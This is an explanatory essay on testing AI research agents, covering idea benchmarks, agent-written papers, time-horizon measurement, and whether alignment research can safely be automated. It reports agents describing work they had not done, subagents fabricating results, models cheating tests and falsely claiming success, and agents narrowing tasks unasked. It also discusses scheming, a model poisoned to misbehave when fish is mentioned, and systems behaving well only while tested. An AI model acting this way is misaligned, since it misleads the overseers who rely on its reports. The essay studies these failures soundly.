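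Some language models have many components, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. On a small device, most of the experts have to stay in storage that is slow to read. In a 2026 paper, human researchers trained the model to keep using the experts it had used recently. One proposal from Qwen3.8-27B matched the paper. Another took a different approach, leaving the model unchanged and predicting from the topic of the prompt which experts to fetch in advance. This is also a reasonable idea, and the comparison doesn't show that it would work less well.

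A model trained on the 2026 papers could have repeated them from memory. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 could not, because their training data ended in August 2024 and February 2025, respectively. They still reached 26 percent of the human level on MATCH-IDEA, compared with 14 percent for the four models released in 2026. Zhong and colleagues also split the human papers at March 2026, when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's training data ended, and found that the model did no better overall on papers it might have seen than on later ones. Memory therefore does not seem to have inflated the scores. The results of the two older models are a fair test of whether they could anticipate research from earlier text alone. Both models did poorly, though neither was a leading model.

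### Hidden experiments in safety papers

Researchers have tried something similar with four AI safety papers from 2026. They hid everything except each paper's main finding, asked seven models to propose the missing experiments, and had Claude Opus 4.8 decide which proposals matched what was hidden. With 64 proposals per attempt, the models between them found all eight hidden items in one paper but only two of seven in another. In every paper, Claude Fable 5 found slightly fewer items on average than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with only four attempts per paper this could easily be chance.

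The hardest paper described a model trained on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. The model seemed harmless until a question mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the hidden findings connected this with inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad examples while telling it to behave badly, hoping that it will behave well without the instruction. None of the models tested made the connection. Even after the researchers revealed one of the five findings, no model found the two deepest.

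One model proposed reversing the recipes, so that everything except the fish was poisonous. This would have been a good test of whether the effect depended on fish in particular, but it scored no points because the researchers had not run it. A critic of the test, who was building a similar one, preferred to ask for experiments that a paper's main claim needs. Those leave less room for disagreement, but choosing them is a smaller part of research taste.

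The researchers also asked the models whether they recognized the papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes for one that did not exist when Haiku was released, so a model's training cutoff is better evidence of whether it could have seen a paper than its own answer.

### Good ideas that nobody had

Any test that rewards resemblance to later papers penalizes good ideas that no researcher had. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) set out to find such ideas, namely research directions that make sense given the literature but that people now working in the field are unlikely to think of.

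They broke 16,068 papers on language models into short statements of method and grouped these into 273 recurring "idea atoms". A small neural network learned which atoms tend to occur in the same paper. Its coherence score for a set of atoms is high if, given some of the atoms, it considers the others likely. A second network learned which atoms tend to occur in the work of the same author. Its availability score is high if several authors' past work is close to the new combination, because one unusually versatile author shouldn't make an idea count as available to the whole field. Artiles and colleagues standardized both scores and ranked every combination of three atoms by

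F = (1 − β) × coherence − β × availability.

The ranking favors combinations that most resemble existing papers when β is 0, and those furthest from what any group of authors has done, whether or not they make sense, when β is 1. Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7 and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the top 300 combinations into research ideas.

The 300 resulting ideas counted as 225 distinct ones by a measure that treats similar ideas as partial duplicates, compared with 57 when Claude chose the atoms in 300 separate requests. Claude's count rose to 198 when it made all 300 choices in one request. Ten human raters, who saw only ten ideas from each method, gave the alien ideas and Claude's ideas the same average quality score, 4.03. Ideas from random combinations got 3.75, so choosing the atoms carefully made only a modest difference to the ratings.

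To check their scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025 and used it to predict which combinations would appear in 2025. Ranked by coherence alone, the top 10,000 of about 1.14 million combinations included 762 of the 2,424 that did appear, 36 times the number expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 had not appeared in any earlier paper, about 2.4 times the number expected by chance. When β was 0.4, the number of new combinations rose to 40, but the total fell to 453. When β was 0.6, the total was 31, not far above the 21 expected by chance.

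So predictions from earlier literature came true mostly when they repeated work researchers had already done. The test also penalizes the truly alien ideas the system is meant to produce, because they would be missing from the following year's papers. Artiles and colleagues accept that one year is too short and that proper evidence would take much longer to collect.

IdeaTaste has the same problem, and Zhong and colleagues address it. They use "taste" to describe the choices a community makes, and they say that a low match does not by itself mean low quality. To see whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without telling them which was which. Half of the proposals at least partly matched a paper, and the other half matched none. On a scale from 0 to 100, the matched proposals scored 15 points below the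 human papers on expected success, and the unmatched ones scored 26 points below. On feasibility, the gaps were 8 and 15 points. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions.

Matching a human paper made almost no difference to a proposal's overall rating, which makes this evidence less decisive. Proposals that matched and those that didn't were both rated about 11 points below the papers. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but got by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Reviewers also identified 86 percent of the proposals as machine-written, which may have influenced their ratings.

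Expected success is a forecast about work nobody has done, and the experiments by Si and colleagues showed how unreliable such forecasts can be. They may be least reliable for unfamiliar ideas, since researchers sometimes overlook a direction because they don't expect it to work. The human papers had another advantage because reviewers read their abstracts, which usually report results when the work is finished.

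Carrying out the unmatched proposals would be a better test. Artiles and colleagues took a step towards this by giving 40 ideas, ten from each of four methods, to an automated research system that ran small experiments and wrote reports. GPT-5.5 compared the reports and on average ranked those from alien ideas highest, followed by those from Claude's, Gemini's and random ideas. In a separate check, GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual human expert 68 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58 percent of the time.

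The system sometimes drifted from the idea it started with. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability at first, but eight of the ten finished reports were. None of the alien ideas drifted this way. So an agent with an unusual idea may also need to avoid turning it into a familiar one as it works.

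## Whole projects given to agents

An agent that runs a whole project has to carry a good idea through programming, failed experiments and writing, and produce a result that other researchers would accept. The first people to test this submitted agents' papers to conferences, where reviewers did not know whether a person or an agent had written them.

### Papers in blind review

In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported the same year that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its Zochi system. This result was more impressive because the paper got into the main proceedings rather than a workshop, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer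 the reviewers.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that such acceptances prove little. Peer review at AI conferences was inconsistent even before agents began writing papers. Submissions have since grown so fast that conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, and many reviewers are inexperienced or work on different topics from the papers they review. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

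An agent's paper also costs little to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If reviewers accept one weak paper in ten, a developer who submits twenty weak papers has an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰). Two of Sakana's three papers fell short, but three are too few to estimate a success rate.

### Two unpublished papers

For their shadow evaluations, published in August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues took questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The goal of the first paper, on "personas", was to separate a language model's personality traits, measure them, and adjust them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

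The second paper was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. Given past patients' records and diagnoses, for example, it can predict new patients' diagnoses without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, its accuracy may drop without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but stays silent when the data change harmlessly, as when a hospital switches to different units of measurement. The alarm had to work without the correct diagnoses, which often arrive late or never, and it had to use some feature particular to this kind of model.

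Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). It had $3,000 for model use, additional credits for GPUs, and full web access. It could hand work to subagents, one of which saw only the finished paper and reviewed it on a NeurIPS form. People intervened only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask each agent to rewrite its paper because the first version was unreadable.

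An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as if reviewing for a top conference.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and a score of 1 means "strong reject".

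### One agent's six days

The TabPFN agent started well, with first ideas that resembled the ones the human team had begun with, according to Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper. It considered six approaches, starting with the most ambitious, and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then decided, 40 hours earlier than its own schedule required, to write a paper arguing that such an alarm was impossible.

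The experiments behind these rejections were small, and the changes in the data were artificial. Small experiments often miss real effects. If each experiment has a 30 percent chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops every idea after one failure will reject 70 percent of its correct ideas. This agent tried and rejected its boldest ideas first.

The agent spent the following days doing competent work on an unpromising paper. Four rented GPU machines kept crashing, and it traced the fault to a missing system directory. It repeated its experiments on a second model, and when the results seemed to overturn its conclusion, it rechecked the statistics and found an error. Other AI systems reviewed the paper ten times and gave it a weak reject each time, and the agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. It said it was finished with three and a half hours left, received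 the extra day, and submitted its final version with two hours and 59 percent of its model budget left.

One of the paper's two main findings was that no alarm can detect a change in the correct answers if the data look the same. This is true of any alarm without access to the correct answers, so establishing it did not require six days of experiments. The other finding was that looking inside the model gives no advantage over methods that work with any model. Nguyen called this a huge leap from a few unsuccessful attempts, and the agent's own reviewer had made the same objection.

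The paper also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. It beat two existing methods on artificial changes, with a score of 0.76 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1. It scored only 0.60 on real changes, and the agent did not run the two existing methods on the real changes.

The personas run went much the same way. The agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours because that method had produced some basic positive results. It later gave up its main positive claim after one early test found nothing. During the extra day it tried a new method in a nine-hour experiment that failed decisively, but by then there was no time to try another. David Africa, who graded the paper, noticed in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting each time it discarded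 one.

### Five kinds of failure

From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring problems:

- The agents misjudged how good a paper needs to be. They presented weak negative results as important findings and relied on artificial or hand-picked data.
- They responded to criticism uncreatively. When a reviewer found a fault in the design, they qualified the conclusion instead of redesigning the experiment.
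- They did not backtrack far enough. They reran experiments and added checks, but neither agent abandoned its approach and started again.
- They were bad at using their resources. Both could check the clock and their spending at any time, yet both finished with more than half of their model budget left.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

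The engineering went much better. Without help, the agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments on rented machines, obtained reviews by email and produced complete papers. The human authors were impressed by the literature reviews and considered a few minor findings relevant to their own work. The final papers could have made more use of this work. The personas paper had 16 references and no figures in its main text, while the human version had 52 references and 15 figures.

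Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make a paper more appealing. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught it every time. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily.

Twelve of the collaborators, who study agents professionally, made predictions before seeing any results. Their median estimates were a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept and a 60 percent chance that it would contain something of interest to the original authors. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Most underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but this rarely happened.

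### A second model, and reasons for caution

OpenClaw might have limited Claude's performance, so Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. It produced another negative result from experiments that were too small. It did find a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the Claude agent had used such data only at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol also mismanaged its budget, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went to testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

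Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers were not blind, although neither complained that the agent's approach was unfamiliar. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them toward negative results. The human authors had worked on their questions for months.

Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. They recruited collaborators with other views and published the expert reviews. Their strongest results are the hardest to attribute to bias, because counting pages or unspent dollars doesn't depend on views about superintelligence.

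The age of the models is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what agents can do now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger ones since August. Even at the time of the test, Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the test with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

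### Conditions that scientists set

A larger test from October 2026 includes newer models. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of American national laboratories. Each scientist proposed at least one unpublished follow-up to their own work and listed the conditions it would have to meet. This produced 15 open problems, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, that an agent can work on entirely by computer.

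About half the problems have no single number to improve. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to map where a theory of laser beams crossing in a plasma stops matching simulations, and which of its assumptions fails first. The scientist has already chosen the question and said what counts as an answer, but the agent has to decide which experiments would provide one.

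The agents knew all the conditions in advance. Some concern integrity, such as whether every number in the paper matches the logs. Others concern completeness (whether the agent has supplied everything the task requires) or sufficiency (whether the results reach the scientist's standard). A submission is valid only if it meets every condition.

Nine agents attempted every problem, and none of the 135 submissions was valid. Of these, 114 failed the integrity conditions, most often because the paper described work the agent had not done, did not match the agent's code, or reported numbers that contradicted the evidence. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity conditions on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

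The result looks much worse than in the shadow evaluations, where the five false results that subagents produced never reached the final papers. Both tests included Claude Opus 4.8, and none of its 15 submissions passed the integrity conditions. The difference is probably partly because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that made a conclusion more attractive, while Lee and colleagues also counted mismatches that could come from carelessness. The list of success conditions may also have given agents a reason to report work they had not done, whereas in the shadow evaluations they could write up a failure.

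Strict marking also partly explains the result of zero out of 135. A submission with a 95 percent chance of passing each of 40 independent conditions would pass all of them only 13 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra marked the submissions as well as competing, and it had the best integrity results, so the ranking of the agents is less reliable than the finding that none of them succeeded. Because these problems are open, some of the scientists' conditions may be impossible to meet, and nobody knows how often a human team would have met them.

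The agents' weaknesses nevertheless resemble those in the shadow evaluations. Lee and colleagues found that agents were too lenient when checking their own work, backtracked too little, and reduced the scope of their task without being asked. The agents had no time limit, but submissions took only about 14 hours on average, even though the researchers relaunched agents up to four or five times to review and improve their work.

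More recent models have the same difficulty with more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### Longer tasks and vaguer ones

METR measures progress with a large collection of tasks that people have also attempted. Its best-known measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half of the time. In simplified form, a model with horizon h completes a task that takes people time t with probability

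P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from tests of publicly available models, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's original results had shown time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. METR updated those results on November 20, 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

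Measurement is difficult partly because evaluators run out of tasks hard enough to test the models. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. On a separate open-ended research task, however, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In November, METR (2026) reported, partly based on information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

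The update also tested judgment more directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. That is a demanding standard, and a yes-or-no verdict can hide progress because designs could improve a lot before any met it. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This fits the results behind the Conceptual Reasoning Index, where people agreed with each other more than with the models.

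Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Several people have examined how well the time horizon measures even checkable tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

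*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the length of task a model can complete today. However, if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong.

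Extrapolating the trend to ordinary work is even riskier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such extrapolations with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios don't measure METR's error, because Naam compares different kinds of task and the extrapolations rely partly on another index. They do suggest that a long horizon on tidy tasks is weak evidence of how AI will perform on untidy ones.

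Much open-ended research has no completion time, so it can't be placed on the scale. Simon spent fifty-two years on the question that occurred to him in the Milwaukee playgrounds, but nobody would count that as a fifty-two-year task with a known chance of success.

### Which failures better tools could mend

Some of the failures in the shadow evaluations were procedural, and a program could prevent them by rejecting papers that are too long or restarting agents that stop early. Kirgis and colleagues barred agents from starting to write in the first 48 hours, but a subagent could waive the rule if it judged that the agent had explored enough. They could easily have written a stricter rule.

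Repairs of this kind would probably not have saved the papers. The scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol resumed work whenever the agent stopped with budget left, and its paper still had most of the same faults. Relaunching the agents in *Into the Unknown* did not produce a valid submission either. Lost memory seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The bug in OpenClaw forced the TabPFN agent to restart from its notes 14 times and the personas agent only five times, but their papers were about equally bad. Even good notes may not be enough. When Epoch AI let Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models write down lessons while playing a complex board game, the models were no better at it after 30 games.

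Small, unconvincing experiments are partly a problem of technique. An agent can calculate beforehand how many cases it needs to detect an effect of a given size, and a scaffold could prevent it from dropping an idea until it has tested that many. But the agent would still have to decide how large an effect is worth finding and what data would convince a skeptic.

Better tools might also help with backtracking. After three rejections, a scaffold could start a fresh agent with no information about the failed approach. The agents could have done this themselves with subagents, but rarely did. In the weak-to-strong experiment at Anthropic, giving agents different starting points kept them from converging on the same few ideas. But those agents could use a score to see which starting point had worked, while here they would have only an AI reviewer to guide them. The AI reviewers in the shadow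 evaluations found many of the faults that the human experts found, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have rejected good papers too.

Of the agents' failures, weighing criticisms badly looks most like a failure of judgment. The personas agent's own reviewer pointed out that the traits were hand-picked, which was one of Africa's main objections, but it also raised many minor points, and the agent gave them all similar weight. Claude Fable 5 made a related mistake when Kirgis and colleagues asked it to improve the scaffold after the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the underlying problems. An agent that builds a scaffold can therefore have the same weakness the scaffold is supposed to correct.

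Stronger models may improve on this without new tools. In the pilot runs, Claude Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, and its papers were so poor that nobody asked the authors to review them. GPT-6 Astra met the integrity conditions nearly twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The collaborators on the shadow evaluations disagreed about what caused the failures. Some blamed a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning, and others a tendency to stick to an early conclusion. The remedies differ, because a fresh start would help an agent that is stuck on an early conclusion but not one that has no better ideas. Running the same project from ten fresh starts would help tell these explanations apart, but experts would then have ten papers to grade instead of one.

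## Whether results nobody can reliably judge can be relied on

The experts who graded the shadow evaluations had little trouble seeing that the agents' papers were bad. A better agent might write a paper with a serious mistake that no expert notices, and somebody would then have to decide whether to act on it. Alignment researchers have argued about this problem most fully, because a leading proposal for making superintelligent AI safe is to let agents do more and more of the safety research. (A superintelligent system would be far more capable than people at nearly everything.)

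### Carlsmith's three grades of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that there is a real chance of doing so. His goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thinks such a system would be easier to make safe than a superintelligence and could then help with the rest of the alignment problem.

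Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Evaluation is easiest when the aim is to raise a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. It is fuzzier in what he calls normal science (a looser use of the term than Kuhn's), where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an interpretation fits the data and what else it predicts. But experiments and mathematics limit the possible answers, and physicists and biologists have a good record of reaching agreement. Experiments and mathematics don't help much in conceptual research, such as philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debates, so people can only think and argue, and disagreements tend to persist.

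Carlsmith grades research by how people can test its results. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. He also counts much alignment research as normal science, including the discovery that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in other ways. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as identifying new dangers and deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe.

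A commenter on the essay objected that normal science also depends on conceptual judgment. For example, published figures for how fast nerve cells reabsorb a neurotransmitter differ about tenfold. The commenter thought that one method actually measures how fast the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. Carlsmith correctly replied that researchers can test this explanation once somebody suggests it, but somebody still has to think of it.

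### Judging the work and where it came from

People can evaluate a result directly, or they can evaluate the process that produced it. A string theorist can check the claims in a string theory textbook, while most other readers have to rely on its authors' reputations and on peer review. Usually people do some of both. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because he doubts Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

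Researchers usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do good work. They know less about what a model is trying to do, so they need either better ways to check its results or evidence of how it behaves when they can't check. For example, they could train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems of difficulty 3, which they cannot grade.

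Carlsmith mainly proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods, using questions with known answers. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

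A method that passed many such tests would deserve some trust on questions whose answers nobody knows. But known answers are scarcest in conceptual fields, where people most need the method. Carlsmith also doubts that a large team of untrained workers could judge new string theory, even if AI systems split the job into small pieces and debated the difficult points for them. Experts might have the same trouble judging research far beyond their own ability.

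### How a safety assessment could be convincing and wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, writing at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to establish that the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming, where scheming means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. They also set aside the possibility that the agents fail to find a solution, since everyone would know that they had failed. They worry that the assessment could convince everyone and still be wrong.

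The argument begins with the fact that nobody can directly measure whether a very capable system is safe. Developers cannot give it a chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of its internal activity, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much each result reveals about the real system. This is probably the hardest part of the argument to dispute.

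Next, they claim that people judge such inferences badly and make the same mistakes as one another. Their evidence comes from the history of science, including physicists' long acceptance of the aether. A few famous mistakes can't establish how often scientists are wrong, and the same history contains many sound inferences. But the argument doesn't require people to be wrong most of the time, since a single important error that all the reviewers share could be enough. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether their field has a paradigm, and they have had little time to discover which errors they share.

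Finally, Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' mistakes will be concentrated among the kinds that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose agents make 100 mistakes of one kind, of which reviewers catch 90, and 100 of another kind, of which they catch 10. After review, 100 mistakes remain, and 90 of them are of the kind that reviewers rarely catch. If developers also train the agents on the reviewers' verdicts, the agents learn to avoid mainly the mistakes that reviewers notice. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, described a similar effect on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A Go program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, then loses badly to a strong player.

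Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce more work than anyone can review carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Once agents invent measures of success for other agents to optimize, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

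The paper's examples of current misbehavior support only part of this. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Both models are now out of date. Their behavior shows that agents can produce false results without a long-term plan to deceive, but people caught these results fairly easily. Evidence of mistakes that reviewers miss is much harder to collect.

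### A hundred studies that count as three

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is careful and honest about its uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each report evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. Suppose n studies each estimate the same quantity with variance σ², and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of r. As *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) explains, the variance of their average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m independent studies has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent studies that would be equally informative:

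m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With 100 studies and a correlation r of 0.3, m is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. The table shows m for other cases. As the number of studies grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 10 studies | 100 studies | 1,000 studies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
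| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

One of the main attractions of agents is that they can do so many studies. But if the correlation between studies is 0.3, going from 10 studies to 1,000 adds less information than one independent study would.

Ignoring the correlation between studies' errors can make people far too confident. Suppose a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each favorable study would by itself double the odds that it is safe. Ten independent studies would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.1 percent that it is unsafe. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the ten studies count as only 2.7 independent ones, so the odds are about 6.5 to 1 and the risk is 13 percent. Banks made a similar mistake before 2008, when they priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from years in which house prices had only risen.

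Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between errors in alignment studies, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The nearest evidence is from experiments in which several models judge the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers simple questions about what follows from a sentence. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02 percent.

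Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models. But the right answer in this experiment was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A mistake that most people make would have counted as correct, so the experiment could not detect the shared human errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

Using more capable judges doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two replies was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, while a group of ten weaker judges was equivalent to 3.5. The three stronger models were still much more accurate, so greater independence doesn't always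 justify using weaker judges. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for research. Judges who look at the same two replies have more opportunity to make the same mistake than agents who study different systems by different methods. But the formula assumes that the correlation is stable. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, all the studies that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once. A developer could avoid combining hundreds of studies by having an agent select the few most important ones, but would then depend on the agent's judgment of which studies matter most.

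### Tests that are too dangerous to run

In most research, people can eventually find out whether a result was right by acting on it. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) points out that the most direct tests are often the most dangerous. For example, testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about its effect on patients. Giving it to patients reveals much more but might kill them.

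Researchers can usually test ideas for making AI more capable fairly directly and safely. It may be hard to judge whether an idea is good, but they can try it and see whether a model's benchmark scores improve. A company can judge even something as vague as a document about its culture by what eventually happens to profits. But an alignment researcher cannot release a possibly misaligned superintelligence, see whether it causes a catastrophe, and then correct its training.

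A task can therefore have a clear criterion of success and still be unsafe to verify. Everyone might agree afterwards that a catastrophe had happened, but the answer would come too late to be useful.

Carlsmith accepts that nobody can run this test, but argues that other experiments can still be useful. People often make good predictions about situations they haven't observed. For example, he can know Bob well enough to be confident, before handing him a butcher knife, that Bob won't stab him. The comparison is helpful, but people have long experience of how others behave around knives. Nobody has observed a superintelligence that could really take power, and such a system might have behaved well earlier because it expected to be tested.

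Drug developers run animal studies and small trials after testing a drug on cells in a dish and before giving it to the general public. Griffin thinks the prospects for automating alignment depend largely on whether researchers can find similar intermediate tests. Experience with one model may be a good guide to the next if each is only slightly more capable than the last, but it may not be if dangerous abilities appear suddenly.

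### Human science has the same faults

Human scientists also share assumptions, write to satisfy reviewers and publish more than anyone can read. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and accept that science has still made great progress, because later work has often exposed mistakes, such as the belief in the aether. This kind of correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on it, because the first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it.

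Their claim that agents' mistakes will be harder to find than people's is a prediction, and some features of agents' work could make mistakes easier to find. An agent's logs can show where it went wrong, as they did in the shadow evaluations, while human researchers seldom keep such thorough records. Other people can also easily rerun an agent's experiment, or change one assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. As Carlsmith notes, alignment researchers have unusually good access to what they study, since they can examine a model's internal activity and repeat experiments at computer speed.

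Repeating a measurement in the same way mainly helps with accidental errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Using a different model should help more, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the gain may be small. Using a different method is probably best, as it was for the makers of thermometers, but someone still has to judge whether two methods that look different share an assumption.

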